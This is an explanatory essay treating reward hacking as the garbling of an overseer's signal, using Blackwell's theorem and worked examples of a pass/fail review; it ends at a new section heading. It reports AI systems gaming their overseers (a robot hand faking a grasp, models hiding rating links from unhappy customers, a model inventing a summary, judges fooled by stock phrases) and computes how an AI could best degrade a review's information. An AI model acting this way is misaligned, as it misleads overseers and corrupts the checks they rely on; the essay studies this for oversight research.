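# Reward Hacking as Garbling of the Signal an Overseer Sees

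## What do "reward hacking" and "garbling" mean?

Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on an imperfect measure of its work but does poorly by the standard its designers had in mind. Garbling is an older term from mathematical statistics. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who has the second could produce the first by adding random errors, without knowing the truth that the signals are about. The two ideas are related because an AI can often raise its score by making good and bad work look more alike to whoever checks it. The checker then has less information, and statisticians worked out in the early 1950s exactly what makes one source of information worse than another.

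A well-known early case is a simulated robot hand from 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to train simulated robots using human choices instead of a prewritten formula for success. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to the goal. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to predict those choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to do whatever the predictor scored highly. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 choices, made in less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

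Grasping went less well. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that in the clip it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators chose clips that looked successful, the predictor learned to score such clips highly, and training pushed the hand to produce more of them. OpenAI solved the problem without a new reward formula, by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth.

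*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. An evaluator sorts its inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart, and its verdict can depend only on the class. From that one camera angle, holding the ball and hovering in front of it fell into the same class. The evaluator also gets no warning of this. Mahran points out that a pass from an evaluator too coarse for the task looks just like a pass from an adequate one.

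### Rewards, proxies and overseers

The person choosing between clips was an overseer, meaning whoever or whatever judges an AI's work and rewards, accepts or rejects it. An overseer can also be a program, such as a suite of software tests, or another AI model. The hand's way of moving was its policy. A policy is the rule, learned or designed, by which an AI chooses what to do or say. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, tries out behaviour, scores it and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Because these adjustments depend only on the score, training favours high-scoring behaviour even when it isn't what the designers intended.

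Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They start from two reward functions, a true one that captures what the designer wants and a proxy that the training uses. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total of true reward that a policy $\pi$ collects, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected total of proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

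$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

This means the proxy can rank one policy above another that is better under the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each room equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans or skips each room, no such reversal occurs.

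That second proxy is a lucky case. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant. Nearly any proxy worth using is therefore hackable in principle. The definition only sorts pairs into hackable and unhackable, so it doesn't measure how much damage a given hack does or show what the overseer could still learn from the score. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative for this sort of reason. An information-based account starts from what the overseer can still learn.

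The term was already in use when the robot hand appeared. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) applied it to an agent that played the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward predictor had to extrapolate to situations that nobody had rated, and the agent settled on hitting the ball back and forth rather than winning or losing a point. The error arose in the predictor, which turns human judgements into a score, and not in a person fooled by a misleading picture. It helps to specify whether "overseer" means the person or the program that stands in for the person, since the two can go wrong separately.

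Specification gaming is closely related to reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and lists the robot hand among some 60 examples. In another example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Anyone watching could have seen that the block was not on the stack, but the overseer was a formula whose only input was that height. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) does. It is convenient to keep "specification gaming" for the narrower case of reward hacking that meets the letter of a task or test without doing what the designers meant the test to check.

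Some recent descriptions of reward hacking focus on appearances. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for a monitor, a classifier or language model that reads an AI's output, reasoning or internal activity and flags misconduct. Under these instructions, the monitor scores each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, described as "manipulating the evaluation process to appear successful" instead of doing the task. It must judge what the response does and disregard the accompanying explanations, since those are part of the appearance too.

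Sycophancy is the habit of shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants, and away from what the model's own evidence supports. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, while making it plain that they love it. A model that has found a serious flaw but praises the plan anyway may well earn the user's approval. The user is then the overseer, and the answer is both the work they rate and their evidence about the plan.

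### Channels and garblings

In the mathematical version, the state is the fact the overseer wants to know. In the simplest case, there are two states, sound work and faulty work. An oversight channel is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each signal the overseer may see.

The example from here on is an invented review of work that is half sound and half faulty. The review passes sound work 90% of the time and faulty work 10% of the time. These pass rates and the corresponding fail rates fully define the channel. The likelihood ratio of a signal is how many times more probable it is in one state than in the other, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of sound work. Since the two states were equally likely before the review, an overseer who sees a pass should put the chance that the work is sound at 90%.

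Now let somebody interfere with the verdicts on their way to the overseer, turning a quarter of them, picked at random, into their opposites. Sound work now passes if the review passed it and the verdict survived, or if the review failed it and the verdict flipped:

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7.$$

The same sum for faulty work gives $0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.3$. The new channel, 70% and 30%, is a garbling of the old one. In general, if $P(x \mid \text{state})$ is the original channel, with signals $x$, then a channel $Q$ with signals $y$ is a garbling of $P$ when there is a table of probabilities $K$ such that, for every state,

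$$Q(y \mid \text{state}) = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{state})\, K(y \mid x).$$

$K(y \mid x)$ is the probability of replacing the original signal $x$ with $y$. In the example, $K$ keeps a verdict with probability 0.75 and flips it with probability 0.25.

The rewriting rule $K$ depends on the original signal $x$ and may not depend on the state. Without that condition, "garbling" would no longer mean adding noise. Suppose a worthless review passes each piece of work with probability one half, whether the work is sound or faulty. A rule that could look up the truth might change every verdict on sound work to a pass and every verdict on faulty work to a fail, which would make the review perfect. A change that depends on the true state as well as the original signal is a state-dependent distortion. The resulting channel may or may not be one that a $K$ that doesn't depend on the state could also have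 produced.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition in work on AI. It defines one observation as at most as informative as another if a single random function turns the second into the first in all states. The same function must work in all states because a player who cannot determine the state must still be able to carry out the conversion.

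### What a channel is worth

Whether a garbling does harm depends on what the overseer does with the signal. Suppose the overseer must accept or reject each piece of work. Accepting sound work scores +1, accepting faulty work scores −1, and rejecting scores 0. The value of a channel in a given decision is the highest expected score the overseer can get by using it.

Without a review, accepting everything and rejecting everything both average 0. With the original review, the best rule is to accept whatever passes. Of all work, 45% is sound and passes, and 5% is faulty and passes, so the review is worth $0.45 - 0.05 = 0.4$. A perfect review would be worth 0.5. After the random flips, accepting whatever passes averages $0.35 - 0.15 = 0.2$, so reversing a quarter of the verdicts halves the review's value.

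| Channel | Sound work passes | Faulty work passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 100% | 0% | unlimited | 0.5 |
| Original review | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.4 |
| A quarter of verdicts flipped | 70% | 30% | about 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Half of verdicts flipped | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The flips reduce the review's value by different amounts in different decisions. Suppose faulty work does more harm, so that accepting it has a payoff of −4. The original review is still worth $0.45 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.25$. The flipped review is worth nothing, because 30% of the work it passes is faulty and the overseer does better to reject everything. If accepting faulty work has a payoff of −10, the overseer does better to reject even the work that the original review passes, so both reviews are worth nothing and the flips make no difference. Whatever the payoffs, the flipped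 review is never worth more than the original.

### Blackwell's theorem

The American statistician David Blackwell turned that observation into a general theory. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) treated what is here called a channel as an experiment, meaning a procedure whose outcome carries information about an unknown state. Two natural ways to rank experiments are by how useful they are to a decision maker and by whether noise alone would turn one into the other. Sherman and Stein showed that these rankings agree when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction.

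By Blackwell's theorem, a garbling of a channel is worth no more than the original in any decision, whatever the payoffs and the prior probabilities of the states. Conversely, a channel that is worth no more than another in every decision is a garbling of it. A channel Blackwell-dominates any garbling of it.

The first half has a short proof. Suppose the overseer has some rule for acting on the garbled signal $y$, and let $d(a \mid y)$ be the probability that the rule picks action $a$. An overseer who has the original signal $x$ can imitate it. She runs $x$ through $K$ herself, with dice or a random-number generator, gets an artificial $y$, and applies the same rule. Her chance of taking action $a$ after seeing $x$ is $d'(a \mid x) = \sum_y K(y \mid x)\, d(a \mid y)$, and so in every state

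$$\sum_x P(x \mid \text{state})\, d'(a \mid x) = \sum_y Q(y \mid \text{state})\, d(a \mid y).$$

In each state, she takes each action exactly as often as the overseer with the garbled signal, so she earns the same on average. She might also find a better rule, so the original channel is worth at least as much as the garbled one. The proof works only if $K$ does not depend on the state. If it did, she would have to know the state to choose which dice to roll, and the state is what she is trying to find out.

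The converse is harder, and the idea is geometric. Suppose there are finitely many states and signals, and suppose $Q$ is *not* a garbling of $P$. Each channel is a table of numbers, so one can think of it as a point in space. The garblings of $P$ form a closed convex set, roughly a solid body without dents, and $Q$ lies outside it. A flat surface then separates $Q$ from the body. Algebraically, there are numbers $u(s, y)$, one for each state $s$ and signal $y$, with

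$$\sum_{s,y} u(s,y)\, Q(y \mid s) \; > \; \sum_{s,y} u(s,y)\, G(y \mid s) \quad \text{for every garbling } G \text{ of } P.$$

Suppose all states are equally likely and the overseer must name one of the signals of $Q$, with a payoff of $u(s,y)$ for naming $y$ in state $s$. An overseer who has $Q$ can name the signal she received, which earns the left-hand side divided by the number of states. An overseer who has $P$ needs a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing which signal to name when she sees $x$. Any such rule is itself a table $K$, so the best she can earn is one of the quantities on the right divided by the same number, which is strictly less. Hence, whenever $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$, $Q$ is the better channel for at least one decision.

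That decision may have payoffs unlike those of any real overseer. So if an altered signal is not a garbling of the original, someone with some set of payoffs would prefer the altered one, but the overseer at hand may be no better off. The theorem also leaves many pairs of channels unranked, because each is better for some decisions.

Blackwell's 1953 paper showed that with only two states, the comparison comes down to the two kinds of error a test can make, which in the review are failing sound work and passing faulty work. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds a third description, in which the more informative channel spreads the overseer's beliefs further apart. The original review moves her probability that the work is sound from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, but after the flips it moves only to 0.7 or 0.3.

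This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the overseer knows which channel she has, so after the flips she treats a pass as 70% assurance rather than 90%. A naive overseer, who reads the signal as if the AI had not altered it, can do worse than the theorem allows for. The second is that the channel is a fixed procedure, as Blackwell's experiments were. But an oversight channel depends partly on the AI, because the AI's policy determines what faulty work looks like, which affects how often it passes. In the robot hand example, the channel depended on both the hand and the camera.

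### The ordering in work on AI

Researchers have occasionally used Blackwell's ordering in AI safety. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one representative work under alignment and safety, Alex Flint's forum post *The Blackwell order as a formalization of knowledge*, which also appears on the AI Alignment Forum's *Information Theory* index page. The post is about what an AI knows, not what an overseer sees. Paxton concludes from it that an AI whose picture of the world is a garbling of reality will decide badly whatever its objective, which slightly overstates the theorem. The theorem guarantees only that the garbled picture is never better for making decisions, and often it is just as good, as with the overseer who loses 10 on faulty work and rejects everything under either review.

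Some game-theoretic models apply the ordering to problems closer to oversight. Emmons and colleagues use it to define when an AI interferes with what a human observes in an assistance game, where the two share a goal that only the human fully knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) uses a two-party version of the ordering, in which the noise affects the human's and the AI's observations together. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) applies the ordering to audits and monitoring logs, where one can always degrade a detailed log into a less informative one but usually cannot reverse the process.

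No single paper appears to state the whole thesis that reward hacking is a garbling of the overseer's signal. Parts of it appear in decision theory, contract economics, assistance games and experiments on language models. The worked calculations that connect these parts, starting with the review of sound and faulty work, are not taken from those sources.

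## When is specification gaming a garbling of what the overseer sees?

Specification gaming garbles the overseer's signal if random noise could have turned the original signal into the altered one. This depends on where the AI interferes. The AI can change verdicts after the review has given them, change what the review examines, or leave the review alone and do worse work. A score can also be wrong from the start, without any interference. These cases are easy to compare using the invented review, which passes 90% of sound work and 10% of faulty work and is worth 0.4 to the overseer.

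*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks differently, into those that exploit a flawed score and those that exploit gaps in the environment, such as a glitch that lets an agent bypass the challenge. That division helps designers decide what to repair, but it doesn't determine what the overseer can still learn, because a flawed score and a software glitch can produce the same pass rates. The calculations below assume that she knows those pass rates, including any changes the AI has made to them.

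### Rewriting verdicts blindly

Suppose the AI can edit the file that stores the verdicts. It tosses a coin for every fail and changes the fail to a pass on heads, without checking whether the work is sound. The pass rates of sound and faulty work become

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

This is a garbling by definition, because the rewriting table $K$ is the same in every state. It keeps every pass and turns a fail into a pass with probability one half. Now 47.5% of all work is sound and passes, and 27.5% is faulty and passes, so the value of the review falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

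Flipping a quarter of the verdicts at random also gave 0.2, but the two garblings affect the verdicts differently. The coin's blind rewriting removes fails at the same rate for sound and faulty work, so a fail is still 9 times more probable for faulty work than for sound work. Only the passes become weaker evidence, with their likelihood ratio falling from 9 to about 1.7. An overseer already inclined to accept work loses little from this, because she needs reliable fails more than reliable passes. If accepting faulty work loses her only 0.2, she averages 0.4 with no review, 0.44 with the honest review and 0.42 after the blind rewriting. Random flips would bring her back to 0.4.

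### Rewriting only the verdicts on faulty work

An AI often knows more about its work than a review reveals. Suppose it knows which pieces are faulty and changes every fail on faulty work to a pass, but leaves the verdicts on sound work alone. Sound work still passes 90% of the time, and faulty work now always passes. Only sound work can now fail, so a fail proves the work is sound.

No table $K$ that is independent of the state could produce this result, in which all faulty work passes and 10% of sound work fails. The honest review passes some faulty work and fails the rest, so $K$ would have to turn both verdicts into passes, and then all sound work would pass too.

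An overseer who knows about the rewriting should accept only work that fails the review, because passed work is slightly more likely to be faulty than sound. Failed work makes up 5% of the total and is all sound, so the review is worth 0.05 to her. The hack is clearly bad for her. But suppose an overseer loses 20 when she accepts faulty work. Under the honest review, accepting whatever passes would average $0.45 - 20 \times 0.05 = -0.55$, so she would reject everything and get 0. With the rewritten verdicts she still gets 0.05. The rewritten review is better than the honest one for any overseer who loses more than 8 on faulty work.

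The extra information comes from the AI. It knew which work was faulty, and its choice of which "fail" verdicts to rewrite revealed part of that knowledge. The new verdict is a garbling of the original verdict together with what the AI knew, but not of the original verdict alone.

Incomplete rewriting can be more damaging than complete rewriting. If the AI rewrites a share $t$ of the fails on faulty work as passes, faulty work passes at a rate of $0.1 + 0.9t$, and the review is worth $0.4 - 0.45t$ until $t$ reaches 8/9. At that point, sound and faulty work both pass 90% of the time, so the verdict carries no information. Above 8/9, a fail becomes evidence of sound work, and the review's value rises to 0.05 at $t = 1$. An AI trying to withhold information from a well-informed overseer would therefore do best to stop at 8/9.

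Nearly all of these incomplete rewrites are garblings, even though the AI used its knowledge of which work was faulty to make them. Someone who knew nothing about the work could produce the same pass rates by changing passes to fails with probability $9t/80$ and fails to passes with probability $81t/80$. For $t = 1/2$, those probabilities are about 5.6% and 50.6%. This method fails only when $81t/80$ exceeds 1, meaning the AI rewrites more than 80 of every 81 fails on faulty work. Whether a distortion is a garbling depends only on the final table of probabilities, not on how the table was produced. So a state-dependent distortion can be a garbling, and here it stops being one only when a fail becomes stronger evidence of sound work than a pass from the honest review was.

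Language models do distort signals in ways that depend on the state. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, and every leading model gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. In one setting, the model was a customer service agent instructed to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. One simulated customer was friendly and satisfied, and the other was hostile. They measured gaming by how much more often the model left out the link with the hostile customer.

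What a model hides by withholding the rating link from dissatisfied customers depends on what the overseer collects. If she sees only the average of the ratings that arrive, the average goes up and the complaints disappear. If she can also see which conversations ended without a link, each missing link is evidence that the customer was dissatisfied. If the model withheld the link from every dissatisfied customer and nobody else, she could tell exactly which customers were dissatisfied.

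Another of their settings is close to the review in which a fail proves sound work. The model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one of the tests required a wrong output, so a correct program would fail it. An overseer who knows which test is wrong can tell from full marks that the program does not solve the intended problem correctly. A grader that only counts passed tests treats full marks as the best possible score.

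### Changing what the review examines

An AI can also interfere before the review takes place. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes a reward from tampering with the program's input. In one hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that gives the intact reward program a false location. The car appears to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

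They also point out that it is hard to say what such an AI has altered. If it puts a picture in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the relation between the image and the fact of interest has changed. An oversight channel, as defined here, runs all the way from the state to the signal, so the picture changes the channel even though the camera still works correctly.

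This sort of interference takes little effort when the judge is a language model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. They report that adding a single symbol or a stock phrase for opening a chain of reasoning was enough to make some judges approve wrong answers, without anyone tampering with the judge or its verdicts. With these additions, the average rate of wrong approvals was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

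In the invented review, suppose the AI disguises all faulty work so well that it passes as often as sound work, 90% of the time. The review then has no value. If the AI disguises only a share $t$ of the faulty work, faulty work passes at a rate of $0.1 + 0.8t$, and the review's value is $0.4 - 0.4t$. Both cases are garblings, as is any mixture of disguising faulty work as sound and sound work as faulty in this review, because both pass rates stay between 10% and 90%.

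Other reviews can behave differently. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) show in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that changing a channel's inputs can make it *more* valuable, which changing its outputs never can. Their example has two equally likely states, A and B. A sensor reads "low" 90% of the time and "high" 10% of the time when the state is A, and always reads "high" when it is B. A decision maker has to name the state. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, give the payoffs as 2 for correctly naming A and 1 for B.

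With the original sensor, the best rule is to answer A after "low" and B after "high". It earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.4.$$

Now let someone swap the inputs, so that the sensor receives B whenever the state is A, and A whenever it is B. The decision maker knows about the swap and reverses her rule. She earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 \times 1 = 1.45.$$

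The sensor misreads only one of its two input states, and the swap moves those errors from the state that matters more to the one that matters less. The swap doesn't make the sensor more accurate, and neither the original channel nor the new one is a garbling of the other.

The second example from Rauh and colleagues answers the objection that a swap shouldn't be compared with noise because it loses no information about the state before the sensor reads it. States A, B and C have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The sensor always reads "low" for A and "high" for C, and for B it reads "high" two thirds of the time. The decision maker earns 1 for correctly answering B or C, and nothing when the state is A. The sensor is good at picking out A, which is useless to her, and it usually gives B the same reading as C, so she averages 3/8.

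Suppose the input is now blurred, so that whenever the state is A or B, the sensor receives A or B at random with equal probability. Its readings no longer distinguish A from B. But when the state is B, the sensor now reads "low" two thirds of the time instead of one third. Half of the time it receives A and reads "low", and another sixth of the time it receives B and reads "low". This makes B easier to tell from C, and the decision maker's average rises to 1/2.

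Blurring the input this way never increases Shannon information, which measures how far a signal reduces uncertainty about the state. Rauh and colleagues use the example to show that Shannon information and usefulness for decisions can move in opposite directions. They also prove that changing the inputs, though it can help with some decisions, cannot produce a channel that strictly dominates the original. In 1958, Shannon proposed his own ordering of channels, which allows random changes to inputs as well as outputs. Lämmel and Shikhman prove that with two states and two signals, no collection of payoffs reproduces this ordering when channels are ranked by whether one is at least as useful as another to every decision maker with those payoffs. The overseer therefore can't assume that an AI that tampers with the inputs has made the review less useful to her, and has to compare the new pass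 rates with the old ones.

### Doing worse work

The AI may do worse work without interfering with the review. If only 10% of the work is sound, 9% of all work is sound and passes, and 9% is faulty and passes. Work that passes now has a 50% chance of being sound, and the review is worth 0.

The channel still has the same pass rates and likelihood ratios, so it has not been garbled, and its place in Blackwell's ordering, which compares channels state by state, is unchanged. If a share $p$ of the work is sound, accepting whatever passes gives an average payoff of $0.9p - 0.1(1-p) = p - 0.1$, so the overseer's payoff falls by the same amount as $p$. Even a perfect review would now be worth only 0.1, because so little of the work is sound.

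In an experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model's hack had no signal to garble. The model had to complete a set of written tasks, one of which was to summarise an article, but the file for that task was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, so its verdict never distinguished real summaries from invented ones. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the file was empty, read the scoring program, and made up a summary. The Lego-stacking arm was similar, since the height of the block's bottom face doesn't distinguish a stacked block from an upturned one.

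Worse work leaves the channel unchanged only if the pass rate of faulty work stays the same, which depends on the kinds of faults. Suppose 90% of faults are obvious and the review always catches them, while the other 10% are subtle and always get through. Faulty work then passes 10% of the time, as before. If an AI switches entirely to subtle faults, the pass rate of faulty work rises to 100%. This produces the same table as rewriting every fail on faulty work as a pass, even though nobody has changed a verdict.

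Whether this switch changes the channel depends on how the states are defined. If the states are "sound" and "faulty", the AI has changed the channel, and the result is not a garbling. If the states are "sound", "obvious fault" and "subtle fault", the pass rates are still 90%, 0% and 100%, and the AI has changed only how common each state is. The choice of states should depend on what the overseer wants to know. If obvious and subtle faults do equal harm, her payoffs don't need to distinguish them, but she still needs to distinguish them to predict the review's result.

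*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between random and systematic checker errors. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right, so their rates stay constant whatever the AI does. Systematic errors depend on features of the question or answer, such as a particular word, so their rates can change as the AI learns to trigger or avoid them. An overseer can be sure that worse work does not change her channel only if the errors are random.

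### A score that ranks work backwards

The last case can occur without interference. A score equal to minus the true reward contains full information about that reward, since anyone who knows the rule can reverse the sign. But an AI trained to maximise the score will look for the worst possible policy.

If the review reverses all its verdicts, it passes 10% of sound work and 90% of faulty work. The overseer then accepts whatever fails and still gets 0.4. The original and reversed reviews are garblings of each other, because reversing verdicts is a rewriting rule that doesn't depend on the state.

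Let $J$ be the pass rate of sound work minus the pass rate of faulty work, which statisticians call Youden's index. Suppose half the work is sound, and the overseer's payoff is +1 for accepting sound work and −1 for accepting faulty work. Accepting only passes then averages $J/2$, and accepting only fails averages $-J/2$. The value of the review is the larger of the two, $|J|/2$. The sign of $J$ doesn't affect this value, but it determines which kind of work passes more often, and so which kind the AI has an incentive to do. Rewriting every fail on faulty work as a pass gives $J = -0.1$, so that hack leaves the overseer a little information and gives the AI a small incentive to do faulty work.

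Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how the sign of $J$ affects training when a language model learns from pass-or-fail verdicts with random errors. In their mathematical model, correct answers take over if $J$ is positive and incorrect answers take over if it is negative. In their experiments on Python programming tasks, the direction of training also changed at $J = 0$.

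The reversed score is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues because it ranks every pair of policies that differ in true reward in the opposite order from the true reward. So a score can be as hackable as possible and still be as informative as the true reward.

Conversely, a garbled score need not be hackable. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for a checker whose errors depend only on the truth. Let $r$ be 1 for sound work and 0 for faulty work, let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which faulty work passes, and let $\rho^-$ be the rate at which sound work fails. Counting a pass as 1, the expected verdict is

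$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r.$$

After the blind rewriting, this is $0.55 + 0.4r$. A policy that produces a share $m$ of sound work gets an expected score of $0.55 + 0.4m$, so a larger share of sound work always raises the expected score. The noisy score therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, although the noise has halved the value of the review to the overseer.

The theorem mentioned earlier, that with every policy allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, has an exception for equivalent rewards, which rank all policies identically. The blindly rewritten review falls under that exception, so it does not contradict the theorem. If two rewards are not equivalent and neither is constant, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

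Skalse and colleagues give a short proof for policies that may depend on their past actions. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Let $\pi^*$ be a best policy under both, and $\pi_\perp$ a worst policy under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that chooses once, at the start, to follow $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the value of $\pi_\lambda$ rises steadily from worst to best under each reward. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same value as some mixture $\pi_\alpha$ under the first reward and as some mixture $\pi_\beta$ under the second.

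If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, one reward ranks the mixture halfway between them above $\pi$ and the other ranks it below, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy. Each reward then puts each policy at the same point on the scale from worst to best as the other does, so they rank all policies alike. For policies that choose their action from the current situation alone, the proof needs a more geometric argument, but the conclusion is the same.

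In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, but not the kitchen, becomes hackable once the robot may clean rooms with some probability. One policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first scores 1 on the proxy and the second 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even when the only policies allowed are near-optimal or nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite, however, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, since training may never reach the policies that make it hackable.

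*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is closer to how people pick proxies in practice. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Average speed meets this requirement as a proxy for short commutes. An AI hacks the reward when it scores well on such a proxy but gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes the reversed score, because its correlation with the true reward is negative. But it measures the correlation before the AI has adapted to the score, so it doesn't show how useful the score will be to an overseer afterwards.

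### Corrupted reward channels

An earlier formal model also treats a misleading reward as a faulty channel. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every situation $s$ that the AI can be in a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$. The AI observes

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

In one example, Everitt and colleagues describe a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the highest possible reading. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else. They contrast this with ordinary noise in rewards, which averages out over many observations, whereas repeated visits to the shower give the same false reading.

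In this model, the AI reads the signal, not the overseer. The AI sees both its situation and the reward, and the corruption depends only on these. A corrupted observation is therefore a garbling of an honest one, even though $C_s$ varies between situations. The main problem is that the AI doesn't know $C_s$, so it cannot interpret the signal correctly.

The paper proves that the AI can't do well without some assumption about the corruption. Rewards run from 0 to 1. For any world with true reward $\dot{R}$, there is a second world with true reward $1 - \dot{R}$ and a corruption function that makes the AI's observations identical in both. The AI must therefore behave the same way in both worlds, and whatever reward it gains in one it misses in the other. As a result, no policy can have a worst-case regret (how far it can fall short of the best policy in the least favourable world) below half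 that of the worst policy. The robot can't rule out that the reward it observes in the shower is accurate and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

Knowing that corruption is rare is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with only two corrupt situations in which an AI that tries to maximise the true reward does almost as badly as possible. It helps if the AI can also check a situation's reward from other situations. Suppose there are two situations, at most one of them corrupt, and the AI reads a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If it can see each reward only from the situation itself, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it can read both rewards from both situations, and the readings agree on 0 and 1, they must be correct. More generally, with at most $q$ corrupt situations, a majority vote among readings from more than $2q$ situations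 is always right.

### The conditions for a garbling

When there are two states and the honest review has two verdicts, likelihood ratios are enough to test for a garbling. Randomly mixing the honest review's two verdicts can produce any distribution of beliefs about the work that stays between 0.1 and 0.9 and averages 0.5, but no others. An altered review is therefore a garbling exactly when none of its verdicts has a likelihood ratio above 9 or below 1/9.

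| What the AI or the designer does | Sound work passes | Faulty work passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of sound work | Likelihood ratio of a fail, in favour of sound work | Value | Garbling of the honest review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest review) | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1/9 | 0.4 | Identical |
| Turns half of all fails into passes | 95% | 55% | about 1.7 | 1/9 | 0.2 | Yes |
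| Turns every fail on faulty work into a pass | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | unlimited | 0.05 | No |
| Disguises all faulty work as sound | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Makes only 10% of the work sound | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1/9 | 0 | Identical |
| Reverses every verdict | 10% | 90% | 1/9 | 9 | 0.4 | Yes, and reversible |

With more states, or an honest review with more than two verdicts, likelihood ratios are no longer enough to determine whether specification gaming is a garbling. One then has to search for a rewriting table $K$ directly, which is a linear programming problem that a computer can solve for channels of moderate size.

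Rewriting verdicts is certain to be a garbling in two situations. One is when the AI knows nothing about the state beyond the verdict it is rewriting, because its changes then can't depend on anything else about the state. The other is when the honest review is perfect, because the verdict is then the same as the state, and a rule that depends on the state depends only on the verdict. It is more useful to compare a hacked signal with the imperfect review the overseer would otherwise have had than with the truth, because every signal is a garbling of the truth. An AI that acts on its own knowledge of the work can produce signals that the imperfect review could not. People tend to compare hacked signals with the truth, as if the honest review were perfect, which may be why it seems natural to call any hack a loss of information.

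Applying the test to a real system requires pass rates for sound and faulty work, both with and without the interference. Measuring them requires some work whose quality the overseer has established independently, which is often the hard part. Egashira and colleagues needed a second, fully reliable checker to measure error rates during training, so they used sums of decimal numbers, for which such a checker exists.

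## When is sycophancy a garbling of what the model knows?

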